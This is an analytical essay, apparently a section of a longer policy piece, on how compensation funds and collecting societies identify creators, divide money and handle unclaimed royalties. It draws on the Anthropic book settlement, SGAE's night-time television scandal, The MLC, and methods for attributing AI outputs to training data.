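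The final list has 482,460 works, or about 12% of those 4 million. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and a US Copyright Office registration made within five years of publication. The registration also had to predate Anthropic's download or come within three months of publication. Most of the books in other languages were unregistered. Eight Italian publishers were among those who wanted the court to widen the list, but it refused (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

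This very strict threshold makes mistaken payments less likely but leaves out most of the people whose work Anthropic took. They can still sue, because the settlement covers only listed works. But a book that missed the registration deadlines does not qualify for the damages of $750 or more that courts commonly award without proof of loss, so few authors would find a lawsuit worthwhile. Some authors were left out only because their publisher forgot to file the paperwork. Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for this, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

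The administrator then had to find the owners. It gathered addresses from authors' organisations, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office, Amazon and web searches. It wrote to 594,945 possible rightsholders, and notices to 506,194 of them did not come back as undeliverable. By the district court's count, those people covered 99.5% of the listed works. Notices to the other 15%, nearly 89,000 people, came back, though many of them presumably had a co-author or publisher at a working address. The administrator expected to spend about $15 million in all, or roughly $31 a work, which is easy to justify when each work is worth some $3,000 but not when a collecting society is looking for the owner of a £1 play.

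### Claims, splits and mistakes

Owners had to submit a claim by 30 March 2026. By mid-April they had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3%. The Authors Guild estimates that the typical rate in class actions is around 10%. The size of the payment must be part of the reason for the difference, but each work also needed only one claim. The Authors Guild explained that any rightsholder could file it, and that an author who did nothing would still get a share if the publisher filed. Publishers could file for a whole catalogue at once. UC Press, the University of California's publisher, planned to claim for all its eligible books and pass on its authors' contact details. The 91.3% is therefore a rate for books, and the proportion of authors who filed for themselves may be much lower.

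For trade and university press books, the default was an even split between author and publisher, and neither had to produce a contract if both accepted it. Authors who had recovered their rights or self-published could claim the full payment. Educational books had no default because their contracts vary too much, so claimants had to state what share they believed their contract gave them.

In September 2026 the administrator let claimants see one another's claims, and many authors found that a publisher had claimed too much. Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad practice in publishing, collected their reports in *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Some publishers had claimed all the money for books still in print. Others had claimed a share of books whose rights had gone back to the author, in one case 16 books by the same author. Kensington's chief executive, Steve Zacharius,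 said there had been a misunderstanding about how to fill in the bulk form. HarperCollins corrected its claims within days, according to several of its authors.

Literary agencies also appeared as claimants, although agents own no rights in the books they sell. Several agencies told their authors that they had claimed nothing. One agent suspected that publishers had taken the payee's name from the contract clause that sends royalties through the agency. If so, the publishers' royalty data was accurate but named the wrong payee for this payment. A few claims looked dishonest. One author wrote that a stranger had claimed 100% of each of her listed works.

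Writer Beware could not count the errors, and it was most likely to hear from authors with complaints. Its post shows that several mistakes recurred across many publishers, but not how many of the 440,490 works they affected. The administrator extended the time for resolving disagreements from 30 days to 60, but corrections were still slow because staff had to review each one by hand. Authors who didn't know about the manual review returned to the website, found the old error and corrected it again.

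Some disagreements were real disputes about money. The Authors Guild thought a publisher might still be owed half if the author recovered the rights after 10 August 2022, the date the settlement uses for the downloads. Authors in the "For Dummies" series objected when their publisher, Wiley, treated those books as educational, and one reported that Wiley had claimed 90%. The official definition covers publishers that sell through educational and professional markets, but these authors argue that their books sell in ordinary bookshops. If the parties cannot agree, a special master, who is a neutral court-appointed lawyer, will decide, and nobody can appeal.

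Payments were due in late November, about a week later than Class Counsel had promised in their September *Status Report* (2026). The payment for each undisputed work was to be $2,203.56, about 70% of its total. The rest depends on a final $450 million from Anthropic, which was due within 30 days of the company's stock market listing in mid-November. The Authors Guild expected payments for works held up by simple errors to follow in December.

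Letting claimants see one another's claims was probably the settlement's best safeguard. A collecting society's members normally see only their own statements, and many of these mistakes would have gone through if authors had seen only their own claims. But this safeguard worked only when the rightful owner logged in and checked. Even a page headed "No Disagreements" could include a wrong claim, as Writer Beware's author found on hers. An author who had died or who ignored the emails would not have objected.

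### Application, automatic enrolment or an intermediary

A fund can wait for people to apply. This gives it current payment details and spares it from guessing, but it misses people who never hear of the fund, don't understand the form or think the sum is too small to bother with. Even good publicity misses some people. Two co-authors told the Anthropic court that they had learned of the settlement from a friend and a relative. One lived in Mexico and could not understand the English notice. Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer, asked to leave the settlement months after the deadline, although the administrator had mailed three notices to his address. Both cases concerned opting out, but people can overlook a notice about claiming money in the same way. The fund also has to reject people who apply for money owed to someone else.

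Automatic enrolment from a public register would reach people who ignore their post. For an equal dividend, a government could start from tax or benefit records and let anyone missing apply. Those records would miss people with no fixed address and those who have never filed a tax return, who are often poor, so applying would have to be easy. Creators are harder to enrol because copyright exists without registration, so no register lists every author. A fund that relied on the US copyright register would leave out most foreign authors and many self-published ones. Registers also go out of date. A copyright entry from 1995 may name a publisher that no longer exists and an author who has since moved.

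A fund can also pay through an *intermediary*, such as a publisher, a record company or an existing collecting society. Intermediaries already know many of the recipients, and they helped the settlement reach 91.3% of its works. They miss people who have no publisher, who have fallen out with one or whose publisher has closed. They also make mistakes in bulk, as Kensington did, and some may prefer to keep the money. A fund that pays countries would always depend on the government as an intermediary, and would miss anyone the government chose to leave out.

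A fund that pays creators should probably collect names from publishers but send the money directly to authors. The settlement does this when a publisher accepts the default split and names the author, who then gets a cheque without filing anything. The arrangement fails if the publisher claims the whole amount and the author is not there to object. A fund should therefore hold back anything above the publisher's default share until the publisher produces the contract, even if nobody has complained.

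## Setting the formula that divides the money

Once a fund knows whom to pay, it needs a rule for how much. In a collecting society, that rule is the distribution key, and most keys have the same form:

payment = net pool × (recipient's weighted uses ÷ all weighted uses)

The net pool is the income left after deductions. A weighted use is a use multiplied by a weight, which makes some uses count for more than others, and the results are often called points. The society divides the net pool by the total number of points to get the value of one point, then pays each member that value times the points their works have earned.

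Extra points don't enlarge the pool, so when one member gains points, all the other members receive less.

### Counting the uses

PRS counts uses from full reports, from samples, and by analogy with similar places. Full reports are the most accurate, but they depend on licensees sending them. Spain's copyright statute, as amended by Jefatura del Estado's *Ley 2/2019, de 1 de marzo* (2019), normally gives licensees 90 days to report what they used. Every licence must also include a penalty for failing to report.

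PRS tends to sample where use is repetitive, according to the Court of Appeal. Sampling suits repetitive use because it works well for songs played often and badly for rare ones. Suppose a society records one play in ten, chosen at random, and multiplies the result by ten. A hit with 3,000 plays should appear about 300 times in the sample, with a typical error of around 5%. A song with three plays has a 73% chance of not appearing (0.9³), and if it appears once, the society credits it with ten plays. On average both songwriters get the right amount, but in most years the writer of the rarely played song gets nothing.

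Unlike sampling errors, which tend to even out over the years, errors from analogy persist. If a society assumes that pubs play what the radio plays, the songs played in a folk pub will earn too little every year, however long it counts radio plays.

### Why societies add weights

A simple count of plays gives a 20-minute orchestral piece the same value as a ten-second jingle, and a song at four in the morning the same value as one at eight in the evening, when far more people are listening. To correct for this, societies weight plays by duration, time of day and audience. They may also weight by genre, to support music that would otherwise earn little. Spanish law lets a society's general assembly adopt rules that take account of a work's cultural importance or of whether a performance is its first.

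Soundreef, a commercial rights manager, sets out some typical weights in its *Políticas de distribución* (2025). It counts a radio play of 20 seconds or less as a quarter of a play. If the station repeats it several times a day, Soundreef counts it at most 60 times a month. A jingle broadcast 300 times a month therefore counts as 15 full plays (60 × ¼), before Soundreef adjusts for the time slot.

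Any such threshold encourages manipulation. A 21-second jingle presumably counts as a full play, so one extra second could quadruple its value. Increasing the weight gradually with each second would avoid this.

Weights can also cut some members' royalties severely. The South African society SAMRO took the position that it could keep 83.3% of the royalties on new arrangements of public-domain works, which amounts to giving those arrangements a weight of one-sixth. Band and Butler (2018) report that the gospel singer Hlengiwe Mhlaba accused SAMRO of underpaying her for 24 arrangements of traditional songs. Some discount seems fair, since the arranger didn't write the tune, but a singer who specialises in traditional music would lose most of her royalties under this rule.

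### Dividing £1,000,000 among four people

Suppose a society has a net pool of £1,000,000 and four members, whose works were played 12,500 times in total. The members and the weights are invented.

| Recipient | Plays | Weight | Every play equal | With weights | Night weight raised to 0.5 | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop songwriter | 3,000 | 1 | £240,000 | £375,000 | £352,941 | £250,000 |
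| Orchestral composer | 500 | 4 | £40,000 | £250,000 | £235,294 | £250,000 |
| Jingle writer | 4,000 | 0.25 | £320,000 | £125,000 | £117,647 | £250,000 |
| Composer of night-time music | 5,000 | 0.4 | £400,000 | £250,000 | £294,118 | £250,000 |

If every play counts the same, each is worth £80 and the night-time composer earns the most. With weights, the four members have 8,000 points in total, each worth £125. The pop songwriter now earns the most, and the orchestral composer's payment rises from £40,000 to £250,000, although nobody's plays have changed.

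A seemingly minor increase in the night-time weight, from 0.4 to 0.5, gives the night-time composer another £44,118 and takes about 6% from each of the other three. The pop songwriter loses £22,059, half of the £44,118, and could easily attribute the loss to a slightly worse year on the radio.

At PRS, managers propose changes to the formula, and a committee with equal numbers of writers and publishers, along with independent directors, reviews them. The committee must consider how a change would affect members' earnings and whether greater accuracy is worth the cost. Equal numbers protect writers from publishers, but not jingle writers from pop songwriters. Before choosing a committee, a fund would need to identify which groups could have conflicting interests in its formula.

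Regulators have sometimes suspended a society's leaders over its formula for dividing royalties. According to Band and Butler, Peru's copyright office found in March 2014 that the music society APDAYC was using questionable rules to measure popularity and distribute royalties. The national competition and intellectual property authority then suspended the society's board.

### The night-time television scheme in Spain

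A member can also gain points by getting more plays, without any change to the weights. Suppose the night-time composer persuades a television channel to broadcast another 5,000 pieces. At a weight of 0.4, these add 2,000 points, which raises the total to 10,000 and lowers the value of each point from £125 to £100. The composer's payment rises from £250,000 to £400,000, and everyone else's falls by a fifth. The channel still pays the same fee. If it also publishes the music and takes half the royalties, it gets £200,000 back.

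Members of SGAE, Spain's society of authors and publishers, allegedly ran a scheme of this kind with people in television, known as *la rueda* (the wheel). The music cost very little to produce. El Plural's *18 detenido en la 'Operación Rueda' contra la SGAE* reports that some members made minimal alterations to existing works, and Band and Butler report that the works were in the public domain. Music Business Worldwide's *Spanish collection society SGAE, plagued by corruption claims, kicked out* reports that the members were often listed as composers and the television stations as publishers. Channels played the music through the night, as background to programmes few people watched, and composer and publisher shared the royalties. Spanish channels pay SGAE a fixed amount, according to Loudest's *SGAE given the boot by CISAC for a period of 1 year*, so the extra plays cost them nothing.

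Music Business Worldwide cites reports that late-night music once accounted for 70% of the money SGAE received from television, while reaching barely 1% of the audience. A crude formula could produce such a split even if every entry in the logs were accurate. Suppose a channel plays music continuously for six hours at night and for a tenth of the other 18 hours. That makes 1.8 hours of daytime music, so a formula that counted only minutes would assign 77% of the money to the night. If the night had 1% of the viewing and the formula weighted each minute by its audience, the night's share would be about 9%.

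Estimates of the total vary. Band and Butler report payments of over €25 million. Del Valle (2020), in *Spain*, reports that by February 2020 Spain's National Court was investigating the role of 14 television channels in a possible fraud of €100 million between 2006 and 2011. The channels included the public broadcaster RTVE, the big private broadcasters Mediaset and Atresmedia, and 11 regional stations. The €100 million was an estimate made during the investigation, not a finding of guilt.

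Years earlier, SGAE had tried to limit the channels' use of their own music, and some of its members objected. Several composers complained about these measures to the competition authority, the CNMC, which closed the case in July 2015 without a penalty (Hernández, 2015, *A remarkable case of the Spanish competition authority vs. the collecting society*). During the inquiry, investigators asked SGAE for any contracts with the channels that included agreed clauses on good editorial practice, according to a CNMC document. A dominant society that treats some members' music less favourably can expect this kind of challenge, even when it has good reason. Putting the rule in a statute would be safer.

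In June 2017, police searched SGAE's headquarters in Madrid and arrested 18 people. (Band and Butler date the arrests to June 2016, but the newspaper report they cite is from a year later.) In the summer of 2018, the three major music publishers and peermusic asked to withdraw their catalogues from SGAE. Warner/Chappell's head in Spain complained that its repertoire received about 1% of the money collected.

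SGAE rejected the publishers' complaints. According to Complete Music Update, it also rejected the conclusion of a review of its distribution practices by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, and cited Spanish court rulings in its favour. It may have had a legal point, since the channels did broadcast the music and a society has to follow its own formula. But that formula rewarded channels for broadcasting music that almost nobody watched or heard.

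### Sanctions and reforms at SGAE

In April 2018, CISAC, the international umbrella body for authors' societies, gave SGAE a report recommending changes to its governance and distribution rules. The report found a "distorted and inequitable distribution of royalties", according to an article on torial, a website for journalists' work. The same article says the Spanish government later blocked SGAE from paying out more than €2.5 million in royalty advances. On 30 May 2019, CISAC's members voted to expel SGAE for a year. SGAE's new president had proposed reforms, but its general assembly had not yet approved them, according to CISAC (2019).

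SGAE stayed out of CISAC for almost two years. When SGAE returned in March 2021, CISAC (2021) listed the changes SGAE had made. It had held new board elections, adopted a code of conduct on conflicts of interest, changed the weights for different categories of music, and separated the pools for music and audiovisual works. It had also capped payments for night-time music at 20%, in line with Spanish law, and started a technology project to deal with inaudible music in usage reports. According to Legrand (2021), in *SGAE gets re-admitted to CISAC after implementing transformative reforms*, SGAE said it had extended the vote to all members and created a supervisory commission.

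The cap is probably the most effective of these changes, because it works however many times a channel plays the music. In the example above, where the night-time composer had gained 5,000 extra plays, a 20% cap would cut the composer's payment from £400,000 to £200,000, and further plays wouldn't raise it. But a cap also cuts payments to honest composers whose work happens to go out at night, and members can still use worthless plays to compete for the capped amount. If night-time music deserves about 9%, as in the example of the channel's schedule, a 20% cap still leaves it with more than twice its fair share.

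Since 2019, Spanish law has required societies that handle several types of work to divide the money for each type separately. Songwriters can still manipulate how the music money is divided, but they can't take money meant for scriptwriters.

The 2019 law also requires any society that collects at least €100 million a year to have an internal control body that supervises how it applies its key. Half the body's members must be independent outsiders, and no member may have a close family tie to the society's directors or have had a business tie to them in the previous five years. The body has its own auditor. Directors must also declare each year how much they received from the society as rightsholders, which would help the control body see whether a change to the weights had benefited the people who approved it.

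In July 2020, SGAE complained to the competition authority about Atresmedia and Mediaset, two of the broadcasters in the criminal investigation, according to the CNMC's *Tarifas Propiedad Intelectual Atresmedia / Mediaset*. In autumn 2026, Spain's Supreme Court annulled a ruling that had spared SGAE a penalty for abusing its dominant position, according to Santos's *El Supremo anula la sentencia que dejó sin sanción a la SGAE* (2026). That case, which is unrelated to night-time television, began in 2017, when rival societies complained that SGAE was making its members hand over all their rights.

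### Why AI training leaves nothing to count

The scheme in Spain exploited a count of plays, but an AI fund for creators would have no such count. A developer can list the texts it used for training, but it can't easily tell how much each one mattered. During training, the model predicts the next word in a text, and software slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, after each attempt. Every text changes the same parameters. When the model later writes a poem, it uses these parameters and doesn't open a particular file, so there is no equivalent of a radio play to count.

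One way to measure a work's contribution would be to retrain the model without it and see how much worse it performs. This would be expensive, and it gives odd answers when works overlap. Suppose two textbooks cover the same material, and training on at least one of them makes a model worth £100 more. Removing either book makes no difference because the model still has the other, so this method would pay both authors nothing.

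The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this problem. It adds the works one at a time in every possible order and averages how much value each work adds. Whichever textbook is added first contributes £100 and the other contributes nothing, so each author gets £50. But the calculation requires knowing what the model would be worth if trained on every possible combination of works. Thirty works have more than a billion combinations, and each would need its own training run.

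Researchers therefore use approximations. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) tested a method that estimates how far each training document pushed a model towards a given answer. The model had 8 billion parameters and over 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training data. They used factual statements for the test and compared the method with others, including keyword search.

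Their method was the best at finding documents that had influenced the model's answers, but the keyword search was better at finding documents that stated the fact. Some influential documents only mentioned the same names or contained similar kinds of facts. The two kinds of document overlapped more as models became larger and trained on more text, so the problem may be smaller in today's models.

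A fund would have to choose between paying the writers who most influenced a model's answer and paying those who supplied the facts in it. Suppose a model correctly answers a question about a minor battle. One historian wrote the only detailed account of the battle, while a hundred other writers helped the model learn how such questions are usually answered. A formula based on influence might give most of the money to the hundred, though most people would probably think the historian deserved more.

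The influence method also requires a lot of computing. It has to run every training document through the model again, which takes roughly as much computing as another pass through training, and then compare the results with each output the fund wants to trace. A fund could trace only a sample of outputs, but it would then miss rarely used works, just as a radio sample does.

Looking for copied text takes less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a system that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training data, searching trillions of tokens in a few seconds. It would work well for song lyrics that a model repeats exactly, as in the Munich case against OpenAI, but would miss paraphrased arguments and imitations of a novelist's style.

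### How collective AI licences can divide the money

STIM, the Swedish music society, launched a collective licence for AI in September 2025. Developers pay a mix of fees and a share of their revenue to train on songs by STIM's members. The first licensee was Songfox, a Swedish start-up. The licence also requires attribution technology, supplied by Sureel, to trace AI-generated music to the songs it drew on.

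If STIM divides money by these traces, Sureel's scores will determine payments as play counts do for radio. Songwriters can at least ask a radio station whether it played a song, but they could not independently check a score of, say, 0.3% for their influence on a generated track unless Sureel let someone test its software.

In April 2025, the Copyright Licensing Agency announced that it was developing a licence for AI training, with ALCS representing writers and a sister organisation representing publishers. British societies divide photocopying money from schools and businesses partly by surveying what a sample of licensees copy. That method does not suit a training licence, because a developer normally copies whole collections at once. The societies could instead divide the money by title, by length or by existing photocopying records. Using photocopying records would cost little, but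 it would favour textbooks that teachers copy over novels that a developer may have found just as useful. India's proposed collective for AI royalties would face the same choice.

The Anthropic settlement used the simplest method, setting the same amount for every book on its list, whether it was a bestseller or had sold a hundred copies. That is unfair to some authors, but it prevented a good deal of argument. The disputes Writer Beware collected were about ownership and shares, not about how much one book was worth relative to another.

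### Precise keys and simple keys

The cost of a precise key can leave most members worse off. Suppose the four-member society could divide its £1,000,000 equally at no cost, or spend £100,000 on collecting usage data and applying weights. The second option would leave £900,000 to divide, and the pop songwriter would receive £337,500, compared with £250,000 under equal shares. The orchestral and night-time composers would each get £225,000 and the jingle writer £112,500, so all three would be better off with equal shares. If each member had one vote, the precise key would lose by three to one. If votes depended on earnings, the pop songwriter would have more influence.

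Equal shares may still be unfair, since the pop songwriter's music may well be worth more to the licensee. But a costly attribution system would be hard to justify for a fund that pays each author £50.

Simple formulas can be manipulated too. If a fund paid a fixed amount for every book, someone could use AI to write a thousand short ones and claim for them all. Paying by length would encourage padding. The Anthropic settlement avoided both problems because its list covered only books that Anthropic had already downloaded, so nobody could write new ones to qualify. A fund that pays every year can't close its list for good, but it could pay only for works that a developer had used and limit how many titles one person can claim for.

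Using attribution software to divide the money would create new incentives to manipulate the results. If a fund paid for word-for-word matches, authors could fill their texts with common phrases that a model is likely to repeat. If it used a more complicated score, large publishers could afford to find out what raises it, but most individual authors couldn't. Such manipulation may be harder to spot than a channel playing obscure music all night.

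A simple formula seems the better starting point for a new AI fund. It could pay a flat amount for each eligible work, with a cap for each recipient and perhaps a lower weight for very short works. The fund could then test attribution software before using it to set payments. Researchers could train small models with and without particular works, measure the difference, and compare it with the software's scores. If the two agree, the fund could divide a small part of the pool by those scores and increase that part as the results improve.

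### What members need to see

Under the 2019 law, a Spanish society's statement must give at least the type of right, the period, the source of the money and the deductions. It does not have to show how many points a member's works earned or how much each point was worth.

A fund should therefore publish the formula and every weight. DAMA, a Spanish society for audiovisual authors, publishes its complete rules in its *Reglamento de Reparto* (2024), which gives the date its members last approved them. The fund should also publish the net pool, the total number of points and the value of one point for each source of income. Recipients would also need their own counts and weights to calculate their payments.

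A fund should also report how much of the money it divided using points based on full reports, on samples and on analogy, since a payment based on analogy deserves less confidence. If it uses attribution software, it should publish test results and let outside researchers run their own tests. It also needs records that make such checks possible. Band and Butler report that a 2017 audit of the Greek society AEPI found that its computer system couldn't produce a report comparing what AEPI had collected for an artist with what it had paid.

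Totals by category may be more useful than long lists of individual plays. A yearly table comparing each time slot's share of the royalties with its share of the audience would have made the Spanish night-time payments easy to notice without revealing any member's income.

Before changing a weight, the fund should run the previous year's data through the old key and the new one and publish the difference for each group of recipients. In the example with four members, this comparison would have shown one person gaining £44,118 and three people losing 6% before anyone voted. It takes little work because the fund already has the data. It can't predict how people will respond to the new weight, so the fund should repeat it a year later with the new data.

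Publishing thresholds helps people exploit them, as with the 21-second jingle. But keeping them secret would mainly disadvantage ordinary members, because insiders would still know them. A fund could publish everything that determines a legitimate payment and keep private the details of its fraud checks, such as which sudden increases in use lead to an investigation.

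## Deciding what happens to unclaimed money

Under any formula, some money will have no identified recipient. At PRS, software identifies about 90% of the works in usage reports and staff find another 2.5% by hand, which leaves about 7.5% unidentified, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (CPO)* (2025). Staff don't try to match sums under £3 (the limit used to be £5) because the search would cost too much. Licence fees cover the unidentified works too, so PRS has to decide what to do with the money.

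### Missing works and missing people

Money can go unpaid because of a failure at any of the matching steps, but being unable to identify a song is a different problem from having the wrong bank details for a songwriter.

When a society knows who is owed money, giving it to someone else is hard to justify. PRS's rules recognise this. After three years, PRS may treat money as "non-distributable" if it cannot identify the owner, but not if it knows who the owner is and can't find them. Under a separate rule, owners it can't find may still forfeit their money after three years. PRS told the tribunal that it had paid none of the missing owners' money to publishers during the period in dispute.

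PRS shares out the money for unidentified songs much sooner. In broadcasting, it divides the whole pool among the songs it has identified, reserves nothing for uses it can't match, and pays any late claim from the next year's revenue. For some smaller online services, it pays out 75% of the money for unmatched uses every year and keeps the other 25% for three years to cover claims and disputes. If it knows the song but not who owns a share of it, it generally holds that share for three years. So the less PRS knows about a use, the sooner other members get the money. This makes some sense, because a garbled title may never lead to an owner, however long the society waits.

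The distinction also matters when reading a society's statistics. In February 2026 The MLC, the American society for streaming royalties, was holding $614.9 million from the licence it has run since 2021, according to its *2025 Annual Royalty Recap*. Of this, $328.2 million, or 7.8% of all the money it had processed, was for recordings it hadn't matched to a song. Another $260.5 million (6.2%) was for matched songs with some shares unclaimed. The remaining $26.2 million (0.6%) was held because of disputes or for other reasons.

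The MLC's match rate of nearly 92% includes $260.5 million that has been matched but not paid. In total, 14.6% of the money was unpaid, almost twice the share that was unmatched. A fund should therefore report the percentage it has paid as well as the percentage it has matched.

### Where the leftovers can go

Suppose a society has £100 to divide among a star, a mid-career writer and a newcomer. It has matched £60 to the star, £25 to the mid-career writer and £5 to the newcomer, but can't match the other £10. With perfect records, it would find that £2 of the £10 belongs to the star, £2 to the mid-career writer and £6 to the newcomer, whose songs are badly registered. The correct payments are £62, £27 and £11.

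| What the society does with the £10 | Star | Mid-career writer | Newcomer | Newcomer's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the true owners | £62.00 | £27.00 | £11.00 | – |
| Divides it pro rata | £66.67 | £27.78 | £5.56 | −£5.44 |
| Divides it equally | £63.33 | £28.33 | £8.33 | −£2.67 |
| Gives it all to newcomers | £60.00 | £25.00 | £15.00 | +£4.00 |
| Searches for another year, then divides the rest pro rata | £63.67 | £27.11 | £8.22 | −£2.78 |
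| Gives it to a cultural fund or back to the licensee | £60.00 | £25.00 | £5.00 | −£6.00 |

*Pro rata distribution* divides the £10 in the ratio 60:25:5, which gives the three members £6.67, £2.78 and £0.56. The newcomer loses £5.44, nearly half the correct payment, and most of that goes to the star. Bad records harm the newcomer twice, first by keeping the newcomer's songs out of the matched money, and then by shrinking the newcomer's share of the unclaimed money, which follows the same proportions.

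*Equal shares* come closer in this example. But they would give the same amount to a member whose songs nobody plays, and people might join a large society just to collect it.

A society can also pay *the group most likely to be owed the money*. Australia's Copyright Agency, which collects fees when schools copy published material, does something like this. According to the Copyright Agency (2026), 6% of its net income from schools will go into a pool for artists and 3% into one for writers, mainly those in periodicals and collected works. It bases these percentages partly on past copying for which teachers gave too little information to identify a rightsholder. Money left over from earlier rounds also goes to the artists and writers. Paying these groups seems sensible, since a teacher who copies a page is probably more likely to record the book's title than the illustrator's name. But a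 society that guesses who is owed can pay a group too much, as in the example, where the newcomer gets £4 too much.

*A longer hold* gives the society more time to find the owners. The table assumes that another year's search costs £1 and finds the owners of half of the £10. The newcomer then gets £8.22 instead of £5.56, even though the society still divides the last £4 pro rata. A related option is to add the leftover money to a later pool. For royalties on home-recording equipment, the U.S. Code lets the Register of Copyrights close a year's account after four years and move any remaining money to the following year's account.

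Spending the money on *a public or cultural purpose* leaves all three members short, but none of them profits directly from another's bad records. PRS's rules allow its council to put non-distributable money into a reserve fund or give it to charity. The people who hand out such grants may also come to depend on unclaimed money.

*Returning it to the payer* costs the members just as much and has a worse side effect, because a concert promoter who failed to send a setlist would get some of the fee back.

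None of these options is always the most accurate. Suppose that £7 of the £10 had belonged to the star, £2 to the mid-career writer and £1 to the newcomer. Pro rata distribution would have sent only 78p to the wrong people, compared with £3.67 for equal shares and £9 for giving it all to newcomers. Pro rata works well when the unclaimed money belongs to much the same people as the money already paid, but badly when some people are much more likely than others to have unclaimed money.

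### Who gains from poor records

The star receives £66.67 if the society divides the unclaimed money pro rata and £62 if it matches everything. Perfect records would cost the star £4.67, even if the search were free. If the society paid for the search from the pool, the star would also bear most of that cost. The newcomer would gain £5.44 from the search but has much less influence if votes depend on earnings.

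This can cause trouble even when everyone is honest. Further searching would be a waste of money for successful songwriters, so a board made up of them could sincerely conclude that it wasn't worth doing.

The same incentive can arise between the writers of one song. When part of a song has no registered owner, PRS generally holds the money for three years and then divides it among the people who did claim shares. A songwriter who knows that a former bandmate wrote a verse would lose money by reminding the bandmate to register.

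A dispute over a British class action shows how much a funder can stand to gain when people don't claim their money. Walter Merricks, a former financial ombudsman, settled a claim against Mastercard on behalf of consumers for £200 million. Innsworth, the company that had funded the case, wanted to allot potential claimants £4.50 each and keep whatever they didn't claim. In practice that would have been all of it, according to New Law Journal's *Merricks funder loses settlement challenge* (2026). The High Court upheld the tribunal's decision to give Innsworth about £68 million instead.

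US law removes part of this incentive. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Music Modernization Act* (2018), a report on the bill that created The MLC, explains that streaming services must pay The MLC's reasonable costs. Rightsholders therefore don't save money when The MLC stops searching. The committee also wrote that unmatched royalties should not cover unreasonable costs, and that regular outside audits must examine how The MLC handles unclaimed money. But rightsholders with well-registered songs still gain from royalties The MLC fails to match.

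### The MLC's inheritance

Before 2021, American streaming services and their contractors matched recordings to songs themselves and kept the money they couldn't match. According to The MLC, 21 services handed over about $397 million of it in 2021, covering 2007 to 2020. The $424.3 million given in some earlier reports predates the final royalty rates.

The MLC has since matched over $317 million of this (nearly 80%) and paid out over $229 million (nearly 58%). The $88 million difference is for songs it has identified but not yet paid for in full. Together with the $80 million it hasn't matched, that leaves about $168 million unpaid.

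These results show that unmatched money can often be matched later. The services had failed to match any of this money, some of it for more than ten years, but a body with a better catalogue then found the right song for four-fifths of it.

Newer royalties follow a similar pattern. The MLC's *May 2026 Royalty Distribution Recap* (2026) reports that it matched over 83% of that month's money at the first attempt, while its match rates for 2021 and 2022 had risen to between 93% and 95%. By February 2026, repeated searches had produced about $205 million in extra payments for royalties first processed between 2021 and 2024, and in May they produced another $7.6 million. The MLC says the improvements are getting smaller, as one would expect once it has found the easier matches.

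### How long to wait

The Music Modernization Act requires The MLC to hold unclaimed money for at least three years while it keeps looking for the owners. After that, it must eventually pay the money to rightsholders according to their "relevant market shares".

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Report on Best Practice Recommendations* (July 2021) announced a study of how The MLC should reduce unclaimed royalties, covering publicity, data quality, matching and the timing of payments. The study recommended that The MLC wait at least five years after the public could first claim songs through its online portal before distributing unclaimed royalties, and then consider whether to wait longer. Billboard's *Copyright Office Recommends MLC's Distribution of Pre-2021 Unmatched Royalties Not Occur* reported that only a test version of the portal seemed to exist at the time.

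The Copyright Office thought it would take more than three years to get the database and portal working and teach people to use them. It preferred accuracy to speed and advised The MLC to "err on the side of holding unclaimed royalties longer", as quoted in JD Supra's *Copyright Office Releases Post-MMA Report on Unclaimed Royalties*. The advice isn't binding, but the law requires The MLC to give it "substantial weight".

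The MLC now plans to start distributing unclaimed royalties in April 2027, according to its *Market Share Distributions*. It will begin with those from January 2021 and then release one more month's worth each month. The January 2021 royalties will have been held for just over six years, twice the legal minimum. The schedule also follows the Office's advice, provided the claiming tools were fully working by April 2022.

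The first payment will be less than $7 million. The MLC will divide it song by song, separately for each streaming service and type of subscription, and add interest. If a song earned 0.1% of the matched royalties from one service's family plan in January 2021, it will get 0.1% of the unclaimed money from that plan. The MLC will pay out the older money it inherited from the streaming services later, but it hasn't announced the dates.

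Under the Act, a publisher that receives unclaimed money because of a songwriter's songs must pass on at least half to that songwriter, even if their contract provides for less. But this helps only songwriters whose songs The MLC has already matched, because the writer of an unmatched song gets no share of the payment.

### Objections to paying by market share

Independent songwriters and publishers complained in 2021 that the biggest publishers would benefit most from the unclaimed money, Billboard reported. These companies have the largest market shares, but relatively little of the missing money is likely to be theirs because they have the best systems for registering songs. Publishers answered that the law allowed The MLC to pay out the money after three years but did not require it to.

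Songwriters' organisations welcomed the Copyright Office's advice to wait, but warned that there was still "a long way to go" in identifying the right recipients (Music Creators of North America, *US music creator organizations SGA, SCL and MCNA applaud Copyright Office*, 2021). They also thought the Office had ignored conflicts of interest on The MLC's board, where publishers outnumber songwriters.

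The Trichordist, a blog critical of The MLC, puts unmatched or unclaimed money at about $20 million a month and questions whether successful songwriters need more of it. The monthly figure is about right. In May 2026, The MLC had $19.2 million of $77.1 million left after its first attempt to find the owners. But it will probably find the owners of much of this later, so multiplying $20 million by 12 overstates the amount that will eventually be distributed by market share.

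The MLC points out that more than 95% of the recordings it hasn't matched have earned less than $1 each, with an average of five to six cents. That percentage is a share of recordings, not of money. At six cents each, it would take about 2.7 billion of these recordings to make up half of the $328.2 million, which is far more than any streaming service offers. Nearly all the money must therefore belong to the remaining few per cent, so The MLC can ignore most of the list and have its staff research the valuable recordings by hand. It plans extra matching work on the 2021 royalties before it pays them out.

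The MLC's approach seems better than immediate pro rata distribution. It has waited, its members can search the unmatched recordings, and its *Unclaimed Accrued Royalties* dashboard shows how much remains from each month of 2021. The weak point is the last step, when the remaining money is paid out by market share. The MLC's late matches could show how much this matters. If the money it matched in the third or fourth year went mostly to small songwriters, the money it still can't match probably belongs disproportionately to small songwriters too, and paying by market share would give much of it to large ones.

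### The songwriters' case against PRS

David Rowntree, Blur's drummer, challenged pro rata distribution in a claim against PRS. He sought to represent about 165,000 songwriters, who would all be included unless they opted out. He accused PRS of abusing its dominant position by imposing unfair terms on its songwriter members.

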